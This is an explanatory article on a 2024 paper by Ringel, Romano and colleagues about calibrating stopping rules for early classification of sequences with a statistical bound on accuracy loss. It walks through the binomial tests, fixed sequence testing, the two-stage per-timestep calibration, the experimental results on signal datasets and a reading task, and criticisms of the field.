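# Yaniv Romano and co-authors on stopping a classifier early with a bounded loss of accuracy

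## What is guaranteed, and how a single threshold is calibrated

Early classification is the task of labelling a sequence, such as a sensor signal, a sound recording or a text, before all of it has arrived or been read. Waiting usually makes the label more reliable, but delay can do harm. Renault, Bondu and colleagues (2024) point to emergency rooms and power-grid control rooms, where people decide under time pressure, and to cyber-attacks, where slow detection gives attackers time to exploit the flaw they have found. Much of the research in this field looks for stopping rules that balance accuracy against earliness, often without any statistical guarantee about how much accuracy is lost.

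In *Early Time Classification with Accumulated Accuracy Gap Control*, Ringel, Cohen and colleagues (2024) let the user set the largest loss of accuracy that early stopping may cause. A calibration procedure then finds a stopping rule that stays within this limit with high probability. In their opening example, a language model reads an encyclopedia article about Ronald Fisher to choose his nationality from four possible answers. The first sentence describes Fisher as British, so ideally the model would stop there. Instead, it uses computing time on each of the following sentences, which cover statistics and genetics and do not change the answer. The same problem arises in song recognition and in computed tomography, where stopping early exposes the patient to less radiation.

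Liran Ringel did this work as master's research at the Technion in Haifa, with Yaniv Romano as advisor. Ringel presented it at a thesis seminar in March 2024 and published it with Romano and three others that July at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. The other co-authors, Regev Cohen, Daniel Freedman and Michael Elad, were then at Verily AI in Israel.

### The stopping rule and the loss

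The starting point is a trained classifier, which the procedure leaves as it is. At each timestep t the classifier produces a label from the part of the sequence read so far. It also comes with a confidence score, a number from 0 to 1 computed from that same part. The score can be as simple as the highest probability that the classifier assigns to any label. The stopping rule compares the score with a threshold λ:

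halt time τ = the first t at which the score is at least λ, or the last timestep if the score never gets there

The score does not have to be an accurate probability of being correct. The guarantee depends on labelled examples, not on what the score means, so it holds even when the score tracks correctness badly. Calibration will then give a cautious threshold, however, and the classifier will read longer than necessary.

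Stopping early does harm when the classifier would have given the right label after reading everything and gives a wrong one at the halt time. The loss L records exactly that event:

L = max(0, 1[full-length prediction is right] − 1[prediction at the halt time is right])

Here 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. So L is 1 when the full-length prediction is right and the early one is wrong, and 0 otherwise. The accuracy gap is the average of L over all sequences.

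The accuracy gap is a stricter measure than the plain drop in accuracy. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 sequences correctly at full length, and stopping early makes 50 of those wrong but corrects 30 others. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, a drop of 2 points, but the accuracy gap is 5% because it counts only the 50 new errors. The gap is always at least as large as the drop, since it doesn't subtract the corrections. A user who accepts a gap of 10% will therefore lose at most 10 points of accuracy.

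The accuracy gap is also relative to the classifier's full-length predictions, so a classifier that is wrong about every sequence at full length has a gap of zero wherever it stops. Calibration does not establish whether the full-length predictions are good enough to use.

### Two guarantees

The user chooses two numbers. Alpha (α) is the largest accuracy gap the user accepts, for instance 10%. Delta (δ) is the accepted probability that calibration yields a rule that exceeds it, for instance 1%. Write G for the accuracy gap of the calibrated rule over all sequences. The marginal guarantee is then

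P(G ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

The probability is over the random draw of the calibration set, the labelled examples that the user kept out of training. If many teams each collected their own calibration set and ran the procedure with δ at 1%, no more than about one team in a hundred should end up with a rule whose true gap exceeds α. The proof requires the calibration sequences and the future ones to be drawn independently from the same distribution, but it makes no assumptions about the form of that distribution or how the classifier works. The guarantee holds for a finite calibration set, not only in the limit of a very large one.

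A rule can keep the accuracy gap within α on average over all sequences and still exceed it among those it halts early. For example, if a rule halts 200 of 1,000 sequences early, with 60 losses, and the other 800 late, with 20 losses, the overall gap is 80 in 1,000, or 8%, which satisfies an α of 10%. Among the early halts, the gap is 60 in 200, or 30%. Someone who receives an early label knows that it came early, so 30% is the relevant figure for them. A single threshold can easily produce this pattern. In the reading task, it kept the overall gap within 10%, but the gap among the earliest halts rose above 10%.

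Ringel and colleagues therefore define a stronger requirement. Let G(t) be the accuracy gap among the sequences that have halted by time t:

G(t) = E[L | τ ≤ t]

The conditional guarantee is

P(G(t) ≤ α for every t ≥ t₀) ≥ 1 − δ

where t₀ is the first timestep by which some sequences can have halted. (Before t₀ the group is empty and G(t) has no meaning.) The rule in the example fails this test, because its gap among the first 200 halts is three times the limit. At the last timestep every sequence has halted, so G(t) there is simply the overall gap G, and any rule that meets the conditional guarantee meets the marginal one too.

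Because the groups are cumulative, though, good results at early timesteps can offset poor ones at later timesteps. Suppose 100 sequences halt at t = 1 with 2 losses, and another 100 halt at t = 2 with 16 losses. The accumulated gap is 2% at the first timestep and 18 in 200, or 9%, at the second. Both are under 10%, even though the gap among the sequences that halt at exactly t = 2 is 16%.

If a share w of the sequences halted by time t halted at exactly t, those halted at t contribute w times their own gap to G(t), so their own gap can be at most α/w. This ceiling is 20% when w is one half, as in the example, but when w is one twentieth it exceeds 100% and constrains nothing. It equals α only at the first timestep where halting occurs, because w is 1 there. The conditional guarantee therefore protects the earliest halts best and may offer little protection at a late timestep where few sequences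 stop.

### Why not every timestep, or every input

A stronger guarantee would limit the gap to at most α at each individual timestep, or for each individual input. Ringel and colleagues consider both unattainable for any useful stopping rule without unrealistic assumptions about the data. They base this on earlier results about prediction intervals, which *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) reviews and extends.

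Barber and colleagues imagine a doctor who predicts a range for each patient's blood pressure after treatment. A marginal guarantee of 95% means that the ranges are right for 95% of patients on average. They could still be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right more than 95% of the time for older patients. A guarantee for each combination of age, history and symptoms would rule this out. But Vovk in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014 proved that a method can give such a guarantee for all data distributions only if its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every combination whose own probability is zero.

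The same reasoning applies to stopping rules. No calibration document is identical to the one the model is reading now, so unless we assume that similar documents behave similarly, the calibration set provides no evidence about whether an early answer would be wrong for this document. Without that assumption, the only rule that is safe for every input is one that never stops early.

Barber and colleagues also considered a weaker guarantee, which holds for every subgroup above a certain size, say every group that makes up at least 10% of patients. They showed that a method that achieves this does essentially no better than the crude solution of running an ordinary marginal method at a much stricter level, with 99.5% intervals in place of 95% ones. It is still feasible to give a guarantee for a limited family of groups named beforehand. The conditional guarantee on halt times is of this kind,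 since its groups are the sequences halted by t = 1, by t = 2 and so on, with at most one group per timestep.

The impossibility claim seems too strong for individual timesteps. The theorem does not apply to values that have a positive probability, and a halt time is such a value, because many sequences can halt at, for example, t = 2. One could count the losses at each timestep and test each count separately with the marginal method's binomial test, but this would take a lot of data. With α at 10% and δ at 1%, each timestep at which the rule may stop would need at least 44 calibration sequences that halt exactly there, even if none of them was a loss. If the rule may stop at any of 200 timesteps, that is at least 8,800 sequences. Accumulating the halts avoids most of this requirement, because the test at each timestep can also use all the earlier halts.

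### Testing one threshold

The simpler of the two calibration procedures, the marginal method, uses one threshold λ for all timesteps and delivers the marginal guarantee. (The conditional guarantee takes a two-stage procedure with a threshold for each timestep.) It is an application of a general scheme for choosing a model's settings, from Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Learn then Test*. The scheme dates from 2021, and Angelopoulos and colleagues published the journal version in the *Annals of Applied Statistics* in 2025. Its central idea is to treat each candidate setting as a hypothesis to refute. For a threshold λ the null hypothesis is that the setting is unsafe:

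H(λ): the accuracy gap with threshold λ is greater than α

Only if the calibration data speak clearly enough against H(λ) may the user adopt λ. The burden of proof thus lies on stopping early.

To test one threshold, run the rule on all n calibration sequences and count the losses, k. The p-value is the probability of seeing k or fewer losses if each sequence independently had a probability of exactly α of being one:

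p = P(Binomial(n, α) ≤ k)

A small p-value means that so few losses would be unlikely if the gap were α. They would be even less likely if the gap were larger, so the test is valid, meaning that whenever H(λ) is true, the probability that p ≤ δ is at most δ. The user rejects H(λ) when p ≤ δ.

With no losses, p is the probability that none of the n sequences has a loss, which is 0.9 to the power n at α = 10%. This first falls below 1% at n = 44, so a user with fewer than 44 calibration sequences cannot certify any threshold at these settings, however good the classifier is. With one loss, the user needs at least 64 sequences, and with two losses, at least 81. Here n includes the calibration sequences that the classifier reads to the end, whose loss is zero by definition.

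With more data, a threshold can pass the test with an observed gap closer to α, but never equal to it. In a calibration set of 1,000 sequences, 80 losses give a p-value of about 0.018, so the threshold fails at δ = 1%. In a set of 3,000, the same 8% loss rate (240 losses) gives a p-value of about 0.0001, and the threshold passes.

The exact binomial calculation comes from Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), who recommend it in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* whenever the loss can only be 0 or 1. It applies here because L is 0 when early stopping fixes an error. If L were −1 in those cases, it would take three values and the binomial distribution would no longer describe it. Hoeffding's inequality in its simplest form, which works for any loss between 0 and 1, would require 231 loss-free sequences instead of the 44 needed with the binomial calculation.

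### From one threshold to the lowest safe one

A user wants the lowest safe threshold, because a lower threshold makes the classifier stop earlier. Ringel and colleagues search a grid from 0 to 1, which has 101 candidates if the steps are 0.01. Testing each candidate at the 1% level and picking the lowest that passes would be a mistake, because each unsafe threshold has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck. With many unsafe thresholds on the grid, the chance that at least one passes can be much higher than 1%.

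The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides δ by the number of tests. It is valid but expensive: with 101 thresholds, even a loss-free calibration set would have to contain 88 sequences. Learn then Test offers a cheaper alternative, fixed sequence testing, for cases where one can guess beforehand which settings are most likely to be safe. With a confidence threshold the guess is easy, since higher thresholds mean more reading. The marginal method then proceeds as follows:

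1. Begin with the fallback λ = ∞. No score reaches it, so the classifier always reads to the end and the accuracy gap is zero.
2. Test λ = 1 on the calibration set. If p ≤ δ, adopt it.
3. Lower λ by one step, test again on the same calibration set, and adopt the new value if p ≤ δ.
4. At the first threshold with p > δ, stop and keep the last value adopted.

Every test uses the full δ, with no correction for the number of tests. To see why this is valid, let λ* be the first unsafe threshold from the top of the list. All the thresholds above λ* are safe, and the procedure tests thresholds in order and stops at its first failure to reject, so it can adopt an unsafe threshold only if it rejects H(λ*). But H(λ*) is true, and the probability of rejecting a true hypothesis is at most δ. If the grid contains no unsafe threshold, the procedure cannot adopt one. The probability of ending with an unsafe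 threshold is therefore at most δ.

The tests all use the same sequences, but the argument holds even if the tests are not independent. It holds only if the user fixes the order of the tests before looking at the calibration data. If the user started with whichever threshold had the smallest p-value, λ* would be chosen by luck, and the δ bound for a single test would no longer apply.

The proof also does not assume that the gap grows steadily as the threshold falls. This is an improvement over the earlier procedure of Bates and colleagues, which required the risk to move in only one direction as the setting changes. In early classification, the risk may rise and then fall. For example, a model might have the right answer after two paragraphs, be misled by the fifth, and recover by the end. A threshold that stops it at the fifth paragraph produces a loss, while a lower one that stops it at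 the second does not. If the gap rises and falls in this way, fixed sequence testing remains valid but may stop at the rise and miss a safe lower threshold, so the classifier reads more text than it needs to. *Adaptive Learn-then-Test* (Zecchin, Park and Simeone, 2025) describes a variant that may be useful when each test takes substantial resources. It runs the tests sequentially, chooses the next one based on the results so far, and can finish in fewer rounds.

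Ringel and colleagues use the marginal method as the baseline in their experiments and do not present it as their main advance. They acknowledge that it closely resembles a procedure in *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling* (Schuster, Fisch and colleagues, 2022), which also stops a computation early. A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, passes each word fragment it generates through a stack of layers. The 2022 procedure skips the remaining layers once a confidence score passes a threshold, whereas early classification skips the rest of the input.

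Schuster and colleagues calibrate in nearly the same way. They test a descending series of thresholds with Learn then Test, stop at the first failure, and fall back on the full model if even the first threshold fails. They also set negative losses to zero, so outputs that improve through early exit do not offset those that get worse. They did this to keep the loss between 0 and 1, and they note that it makes the bound conservative. Their text-quality scores can take any value in that range, so they could not use the exact binomial test and used a somewhat looser bound. They also offer a version that needs no labels, because it compares the early output with the full model's output instead of a reference answer.

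Schuster and colleagues also found that using the same threshold at every position gave them only coarse control. On a news-summarisation task, lowering the threshold slightly could reduce the similarity to the full model's output by more than 10 points. Searching over a separate threshold for each position seemed too large a task, so they made a single threshold decay along the output by a fixed formula, which gave them usable intermediate settings.

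## How a separate threshold is calibrated for each timestep

With a single threshold, the classifier handles a score of 0.8 the same way after the first paragraph as after the ninth, even if it is wrong far more often after the first. To meet the conditional guarantee, Ringel and colleagues give each timestep its own threshold. The thresholds form a vector λ = (λ₁, λ₂, …, λ_T), where T is the number of timesteps, and the classifier halts at the first timestep t where its score is at least λ_t. If λ_t is ∞, the classifier never halts early at timestep t.

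There are far too many candidate vectors to test one after another, as a user does to calibrate the single threshold. With 101 grid values plus ∞ for each entry, ten timesteps allow 102¹⁰ vectors, or about 10²⁰, and each further timestep multiplies the number by 102.

Fixed sequence testing also needs an order, and threshold vectors have no obvious order. A single threshold of 0.9 is safer than one of 0.6, but it is unclear whether (0.9, 0.6) is safer than (0.6, 0.9). If a poor vector comes early in the list, testing stops before it reaches the useful ones.

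The last obstacle is sample size. The conditional guarantee applies to the sequences halted by time t, and there may be few of these at the first timesteps. With so few, the binomial p-value can stay above δ even if the true gap is well below α.

The solution builds on split fixed sequence testing, which Angelopoulos and colleagues proposed for settings with several parameters and no natural order. The user divides the calibration set in two, uses the first part to choose a short, ordered list of candidates, and tests them on the second. Ringel and colleagues keep this division, with equal halves in their main experiments, but use the order of the timesteps to build the list.

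### Stage 1: choosing candidates forwards in time

The first stage begins with every entry set to ∞. At t = 1, it tries the grid values in increasing order from 0 and keeps the first one for which the accumulated gap on the first half of the data is at most α. It then repeats the search at t = 2 with λ₁ held fixed, and continues through the last timestep, each time holding the earlier entries fixed. If no grid value keeps the gap within α at some timestep, that entry stays at ∞.

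This greedy search takes little computation because it never revisits a choice. Whether a sequence has halted by time t depends only on the thresholds up to t, so later thresholds can't change the gap at t. Ten timesteps therefore require at most 1,010 trials. The amount of computation is proportional to the number of timesteps times the number of grid values times the number of sequences, so 1,000 sequences require about a million simple checks. The classifier processes each sequence only once, since the search can reuse the stored scores and predictions.

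The last threshold is always 0. At the last timestep the classifier has read the whole input, so its label is the full-length prediction and stopping there cannot cause a loss.

The resulting vector of thresholds is not guaranteed to keep the true gap within α. The search lowers each threshold until the observed gap is as close to α as the grid allows, and an observed gap just under 10% is weak evidence that the true gap is under 10%. The search also tends to select thresholds that did well by luck, because it takes the lowest of up to 101 values that qualifies on these particular sequences. When Ringel and colleagues ran this stage alone, it did not reliably keep the gap within α. A more cautious version would choose the lowest threshold whose p-value is at most δ, but they found that this led to similar halt times and kept the simpler search.

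### Stage 2: testing backwards in time

The second stage uses only the other half of the data. It starts from the rule that never stops early and puts the candidate thresholds back one at a time, beginning with the last. Write η₁, …, η_T for the candidates from Stage 1. For four timesteps the list is:

- Rule 4: (∞, ∞, ∞, η₄)
- Rule 3: (∞, ∞, η₃, η₄)
- Rule 2: (∞, η₂, η₃, η₄)
- Rule 1: (η₁, η₂, η₃, η₄)

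The procedure applies fixed sequence testing to this list, again with full reading as the fallback.

Each rule changes one ∞ in the previous rule to a finite threshold, so it halts every sequence no later than the previous rule does. The last rule to pass is therefore the fastest of those that pass. This order works well if the classifier's accuracy gap tends to shrink as it reads more of the sequence, because the safer rules then come first. It also leaves the earliest timesteps, which often have few halts, until the end.

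Rule t must pass a separate test at every time from t to T. At each of these times, the procedure counts the held-out sequences halted so far and the losses among them, then uses both counts to compute the binomial p-value. Results from the previous rule can't be reused because allowing halts at t makes some sequences halt there instead of later, which changes the halted group and its losses at later times too.

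There are at most T(T + 1)/2 tests in total, or 55 for ten timesteps. The amount of computation grows with the square of the number of timesteps, times the number of held-out sequences. The fineness of the grid no longer affects the amount of computation, because Stage 1 leaves only one candidate per timestep.

### Why all these tests need no correction

A rule is accepted only if it passes the test at every time, which is the same as requiring its largest p-value to be at most δ. The dozens of tests at the 1% level therefore need no correction like Bonferroni's, which is for cases where passing one test by chance is enough to cause a mistake.

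Suppose that a rule is unsafe, which means that its true accumulated gap exceeds α at some time s. To accept the rule, the procedure must get a p-value of at most δ at every time, including s. So

P(all p-values ≤ δ) ≤ P(p-value at s ≤ δ) ≤ δ

The second inequality holds because the single test at s is valid. Further tests at other times can only make a wrong acceptance less likely, even though the tests share most of their sequences. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved this for any set of risks that a user wants to control together. The extra tests do reduce power, because a safe rule has more chances to fail one.

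Proposition 2 of Ringel and colleagues states that the final rule satisfies the conditional guarantee, and its proof combines this argument with two others. The first shows that each p-value is valid. The number of held-out sequences that the rule halts by a given time is random, but they are still independent draws from the population of sequences it halts by then. Given their number, the count of losses therefore follows a binomial distribution whose success probability is the true accumulated gap.

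Stage 1 fixed the list of candidate rules and their order without using the second half of the data, so the order was set independently of those data, as fixed sequence testing requires. The probability of ending with an unsafe rule is therefore at most δ, whatever list Stage 1 produced. A bad search in Stage 1 can still make the final rule slow.

### A worked example

Take four timesteps, α = 10%, δ = 1% and 2,000 invented calibration sequences, 1,000 in each half. At t = 1, a threshold of 0.89 halts 204 sequences of the first half with 22 losses, a gap of 10.8%. A threshold of 0.90 halts 200 with 20 losses, which is exactly 10%, so Stage 1 chooses 0.90. It continues in the same way:

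| Timestep | Candidate threshold | Halted so far | Losses so far | Accumulated gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 200 | 20 | 10.0% |
| 2 | 0.80 | 400 | 38 | 9.5% |
| 3 | 0.60 | 700 | 66 | 9.4% |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 66 | 6.6% |

Stage 2 then tests the four rules on the second half:

| Rule | Time | Halted so far | Losses so far | p-value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4: (∞, ∞, ∞, 0) | 4 | 1,000 | 0 | below 0.0001 | pass |
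| 3: (∞, ∞, 0.60, 0) | 3 | 690 | 36 | below 0.0001 | pass |
| | 4 | 1,000 | 36 | below 0.0001 | pass |
| 2: (∞, 0.80, 0.60, 0) | 2 | 390 | 23 | 0.0027 | pass |
| | 3 | 700 | 49 | 0.0035 | pass |
| | 4 | 1,000 | 49 | below 0.0001 | pass |
| 1: (0.90, 0.80, 0.60, 0) | 1 | 210 | 19 | 0.38 | fail |

The final rule is rule 2. It never halts at the first timestep, and on average it reads 2.9 of the four.

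Rule 1 fails although its observed gap at t = 1 is only 9%, because with 210 halts the test allows at most 11 losses. Such a failure is expected at the first timestep. Stage 1 set that threshold to bring the gap close to 10%, and if the true gap is also close to 10%, the rule will rarely pass a test at the 1% level.

Rule 2 has a wider margin, with a gap of only 5.9% among all sequences halted at t = 2, even though Stage 1 measured an accumulated gap of 9.5% at that timestep. The Stage 1 figure included the 20 losses from sequences halted at t = 1. Under rule 2, these sequences wait until t = 2, when the classifier gets more of them right. Waiting can lower the gap in a similar way at any later timestep, provided that it improves the predictions.

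### One sparse timestep can block all the earlier ones

Rule t cannot halt any sequence before timestep t, so its first test uses only sequences that halt exactly at t. With α at 10% and δ at 1%, at least 44 sequences must halt there. If fewer do, the procedure ends without testing the thresholds for earlier timesteps.

The procedure does not need 44 different sequences for each timestep. When it tests rule t, the sequences that an earlier threshold might eventually halt are still being read, so they count if their score at t is high enough. A sequence that the classifier is confident about can therefore count at many timesteps. A timestep has too little data only if few held-out sequences reach its threshold.

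The greedy search can create such timesteps. If the accumulated gap has reached 10% by t = 2, the gap among the sequences that halt at t = 3 must be at most 10%. When the remaining sequences are hard to classify, this may require a very high threshold that few of them reach.

Suppose that in the example Stage 1 had set the threshold at t = 3 to 0.98 instead of 0.60, and that 40 held-out sequences reached that threshold, with no losses. The p-value is 0.9⁴⁰, or about 0.015, so rule 3 fails and the classifier must read every sequence to the end. Yet the rule (∞, 0.80, ∞, 0), which skips the third timestep, would have passed all its tests. It halts 390 sequences at t = 2 with 23 losses, for a p-value of 0.0027. The order of testing therefore prevents early stopping that the data would have supported.

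The published algorithm also ends if no held-out sequence has halted by the time under test. An ∞ in the candidate vector causes this, so replacing a sparse threshold with ∞ would not help by itself. But a rule with ∞ at t is identical to the rule that has just passed, so the procedure could move on to t − 1 without a new test. The proof would still hold if the user used only the first half of the data to choose which timesteps to skip. Angelopoulos and colleagues took a comparable precaution with a classifier that may decline to answer. Its error rate counts only the inputs it answers, and they left out thresholds at which it answered fewer than 25 inputs.

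As another remedy, the original framework allows fixed sequence testing to start at several places in the list if the user divides δ among them. With two starting points, each test would use a level of 0.5%, and a loss-free timestep would need 51 halts instead of 44. In the modified example, a second start at rule 2 would succeed because its p-value, 0.0027, is below 0.005. Ringel and colleagues use a single start. *Semi-Supervised Risk Control via Prediction-Powered Inference* (Einbinder, Ringel and Romano, 2024) later addressed the shortage of labelled data more directly by adding unlabelled sequences.

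### Pareto Testing

Pareto Testing also narrows down the candidates on one part of the data and tests them on another. In *Efficiently Controlling Multiple Risks with Pareto Testing*, Laufer-Goldshtein, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed it for models with several adjustable settings. They applied it mainly to a transformer with three thresholds, which determine how many word fragments it drops, how many layers it skips and how many attention heads (parallel units within a layer) it removes. The user sets a limit on the loss of accuracy and wants the least computation within that limit.

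The first stage looks for the Pareto frontier, the settings for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. It sorts these settings from smallest to largest p-value, as estimated on the first part of the data. The second stage applies fixed sequence testing on the other part and chooses the setting that passed and uses the fewest resources. When there are several risks to control, it uses the largest of their p-values, as Ringel and colleagues do.

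On five text-classification tasks, Pareto Testing needed the least computation of the risk-controlling methods that Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues compared. A split procedure that ordered all settings by estimated p-value alone needed more, because settings with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much computation they use. The list of Ringel and colleagues avoids this problem because every rule on it is at least as fast as the one before.

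The two methods differ mainly in how they find their candidates. Laufer-Goldshtein and colleagues searched a grid of 6,480 combinations, an approach that is feasible for three thresholds but not for ten or a hundred. They also used an off-the-shelf optimiser, which gave reasonable results after 50 evaluations, although the full grid was better at some accuracy limits. *Uncertainty Quantification and Risk Control for Multiple Sound Source Localization* (2026), which applies Pareto Testing to locating several sounds at once, also allows either a grid or a general-purpose optimiser. The greedy search can handle long sequences because it uses the fact that later thresholds cannot affect earlier gaps, which such an optimiser does not use.

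However, Pareto Testing is more flexible in its testing order. In the modified example, sorting the four rules by their estimated p-values would probably have put the sparse rule 3 after rule 2, so rule 3's failure would not have blocked rule 2, the better rule. Ringel and colleagues did not run Pareto Testing on their own tasks, so it is unclear how often this advantage would outweigh the harder search.

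## What the experiments show

Ringel and colleagues tested both calibration methods on five public datasets of recorded signals and on one reading task, with α at 10% and δ at 1% throughout. The results date from 2024, but the signal classifiers are LSTMs, a type of recurrent network from 1997, and the language model is from 2023. The halt times could be quite different with newer models.

### Five datasets of recorded signals

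| Dataset | What the classifier identifies | Sequences | Timesteps | Classes | Sequences per calibration set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiselac | Land cover | 99,687 | 23 | 9 | about 6,650 |
| ElectricDevices | Electrical devices | 16,637 | 96 | 7 | about 1,110 |
| PenDigits | Handwritten digits, from pen strokes | 10,992 | 8 | 10 | about 730 |
| Crop | Crops | 24,000 | 46 | 24 | 1,600 |
| WalkingSittingStanding | Human movement, from smartphone sensors | 10,299 | 206 | 6 | about 690 |

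Ringel and colleagues used 80% of each dataset for training and divided the rest equally between two calibration sets and a test set. The conditional method uses one calibration set for each of its two stages, while the marginal method pools both sets. All results are averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test data.

An LSTM reads one timestep at a time and keeps a running internal state. The networks were small, with one layer of 32 units for four of the datasets and two layers of 256 for the movement data. Each outputs the probabilities of the labels and an estimate of how likely the chosen label is to be right, which serves as the confidence score. Ringel and colleagues trained the networks on every beginning of each training sequence, so the networks can give a label at any timestep.

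| Dataset (full-length accuracy) | Method | Accuracy at halt time | Gap, earliest 20% of halts | Gap, earliest 50% | Gap, all | Average normalised halt time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiselac (81.6%) | Marginal | 75.7% | 8.1% | 8.4% | 9.3% | 0.209 |
| | Conditional | 77.1% | 6.4% | 6.5% | 8.5% | 0.215 |
| ElectricDevices (87.3%) | Marginal | 80.9% | 11.7% | 10.8% | 7.9% | 0.471 |
| | Conditional | 82.5% | 3.0% | 3.1% | 7.5% | 0.552 |
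| PenDigits (98.9%) | Marginal | 91.2% | 8.6% | 9.0% | 8.0% | 0.446 |
| | Conditional | 94.0% | 4.9% | 5.0% | 5.1% | 0.567 |
| Crop (67.3%) | Marginal | 60.8% | 17.1% | 13.5% | 8.6% | 0.580 |
| | Conditional | 64.2% | 5.7% | 6.3% | 7.9% | 0.450 |
| WalkingSittingStanding (96.2%) | Marginal | 88.4% | 0.4% | 5.4% | 7.9% | 0.125 |
| | Conditional | 90.1% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 6.7% | 0.061 |

Both methods kept the overall gap below 10% on every dataset. On Crop, however, the marginal method's gap was 17.1% among the earliest fifth of halts, compared with 5.7% for the conditional method. The marginal method's gap also exceeded 10% among the early halts on ElectricDevices. On the other three datasets, its gap among early halts stayed below 10%, and on the movement data the gap was smallest among the earliest halts.

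On Tiselac, early stopping also corrected many errors. Under the marginal method, accuracy fell by 5.9 points, from 81.6% to 75.7%, while the accuracy gap was 9.3%. The corrections account for the 3.4-point difference. On PenDigits, the classifier makes few errors on full-length inputs, so early stopping had little to correct, and the 7.7-point fall in accuracy was close to the accuracy gap of 8.0%.

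These averages cannot confirm the 1% failure rate. Ringel and colleagues also plotted the accumulated gap for each split separately, but 100 splits give only a rough check of a 1% rate, especially because they reuse the same sequences.

### Why some results are more cautious than others

The amount of calibration data largely determines how close the marginal method comes to 10%. For Tiselac, with about 13,300 pooled sequences, the binomial test accepts an observed gap of up to about 9.4%, and the average gap on the test data was 9.3%. For PenDigits, with about 1,470 sequences, it accepts a gap of up to about 8.1%, and the average was 8.0%.

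The conditional method was most cautious on PenDigits, with a gap of only 5.1%. Its second stage uses about 730 PenDigits sequences. Even at the last timestep, when all of them have halted, the test accepts a gap of at most about 7.4%, and the limit is lower at earlier timesteps, when fewer have halted. Sample size cannot be the whole explanation, because the movement dataset has slightly fewer sequences but a larger gap, 6.7%. Another cause may be that PenDigits has only eight timesteps, so if a threshold fails its test, the classifier has to read another eighth of the sequence. On the movement data, it has to read only one more of 206 timesteps.

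### How a stricter guarantee can mean less reading

The conditional method stopped earlier on average than the marginal method on two of the five datasets, Crop and WalkingSittingStanding, even though its guarantee is stronger. Ringel and colleagues attribute the earlier stopping to the conditional method's separate thresholds for each timestep.

On Crop, the single threshold was too low for the early timesteps and too high for the later ones. The half of the sequences that halted first had a gap of 13.5%. The overall gap was 8.6%, so the other half must have had a gap of about 3.7%, which means the classifier read many of those sequences for longer than the limit required. With the conditional method, the gap was 6.3% in the first half and about 9.5% in the second. By preventing many of the risky early halts, the method could allow more errors later, and the average halt time fell from about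 27 to 21 of the 46 timesteps.

On the movement data, by contrast, the single threshold was too strict at the start, where the gap among the earliest fifth of halts was 0.4%. Separate thresholds raised this gap to 3.3%, still far below the limit, and cut the average number of timesteps the classifier read from 26 to about 13.

Ringel and colleagues say in the abstract that they can save up to 94% of the timesteps. That figure comes from this result, since a normalised halt time of 0.061 means that the classifier skipped 93.9% of them. On the other four datasets, the conditional method saved between 43% and 79%. The percentage also depends on how long the recordings are. If a person walks throughout a recording, a short stretch may be enough to recognise walking, so doubling the recording's length would increase the percentage saved without any improvement in the method.

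Stopping early also raised the error rate on the movement data, from 3.8% to 9.9%. A 10% limit is generous for a classifier that is rarely wrong, and a user who needs high accuracy would have to choose a smaller α and accept later halts. On Tiselac, Ringel and colleagues varied α and found that the average halt time fell as they allowed a larger accuracy gap.

### The reading task

For the reading task, Ringel and colleagues used QuALITY, a dataset of 4,609 four-answer multiple-choice questions about long texts. They divided each text into ten groups of sentences. At each timestep they gave Vicuna-13B, an openly available language model, the text up to that point, the question and the four answers. The confidence score was the highest probability the model assigned to any answer. They used 3,073 questions for calibration and 1,536 for testing, again over 100 random splits.

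The marginal method had an average normalised halt time of 0.483, so the model read just under half of the text on average. The method halted on many questions after the first part, where its gap tended to exceed 10%. The conditional method kept the accumulated gap below 10% at every timestep, but its average halt time was 0.831. The stronger guarantee reduced the saving from 52% to 17% of the text.

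To see what the Stage 2 tests contribute, Ringel and colleagues also ran the method without them, using the Stage 1 thresholds directly. The accumulated gap then scattered around 10% from split to split instead of staying below it.

The conditional method differs from the marginal one in both the strength of its guarantee and the number of thresholds it uses, and no experiment separates the effects of these two differences. One could calibrate a single threshold to meet the conditional guarantee, or a vector of thresholds to meet only the marginal one. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how much of the extra reading on QuALITY is needed to protect the accuracy of early halts.

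### What the comparisons leave out

The marginal method is the only baseline in these experiments. Ringel and colleagues did not compare their halt times with those of established early-classification methods, which might stop sooner at the same accuracy.

Romano and co-authors measured savings in timesteps and gave no running times. Timesteps are the natural unit for a signal that arrives live. For a text already available, the main benefit of stopping early is less computation, but each timestep in the reading task requires a new, longer prompt. If the model processes every prompt from scratch, stopping after four of the ten parts means processing 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 = 10 parts, as many as in one reading of the whole text. At an average halt time of 8.3 parts, the total is almost four full readings. Software can avoid most of this repetition by storing the computations for text the model has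 already processed, if the text comes before the question in the prompt.

The bound is also less useful when the full-length classifier is inaccurate. On Crop, the full-length predictions were right 67.3% of the time, so with a gap of 7.9%, more than a third of the early labels were wrong. Ringel and colleagues did not report Vicuna's full-length accuracy on QuALITY, which makes the 10% limit hard to interpret. A gap of 10% means losing one in nine correct answers if the model is right on 90% of questions, but one in four if it is right on 40%.

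### Are the benchmarks realistic?

Wu, Der and Keogh (2021) raised a more basic objection to the whole field in *When is Early Classification of Time Series Meaningful?* They argued that researchers had defined the problem so vaguely that their methods might never work in practice, and they knew of no early-classification algorithm in real use. They blamed much of this on the format of the UCR archive, the standard collection of test data, in which all sequences in a dataset have the same length and start at roughly the same point in the event.

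A live stream has no such boundaries. Wu and colleagues imagine a system that has learned to recognise the spoken words "cat" and "dog" early. It would raise false alarms at "catalog" and "dogmatic", which begin the same way. A system trained on "lightweight" would react to "light" alone, and one trained on "flower" would react to "flour". To show that the problem is not limited to speech, they inserted gestures from GunPoint, a dataset of people either drawing a gun or pointing a finger, into long stretches of random data. TEASER, a well-known early-classification method, then produced thousands of false alarms for every correct one.

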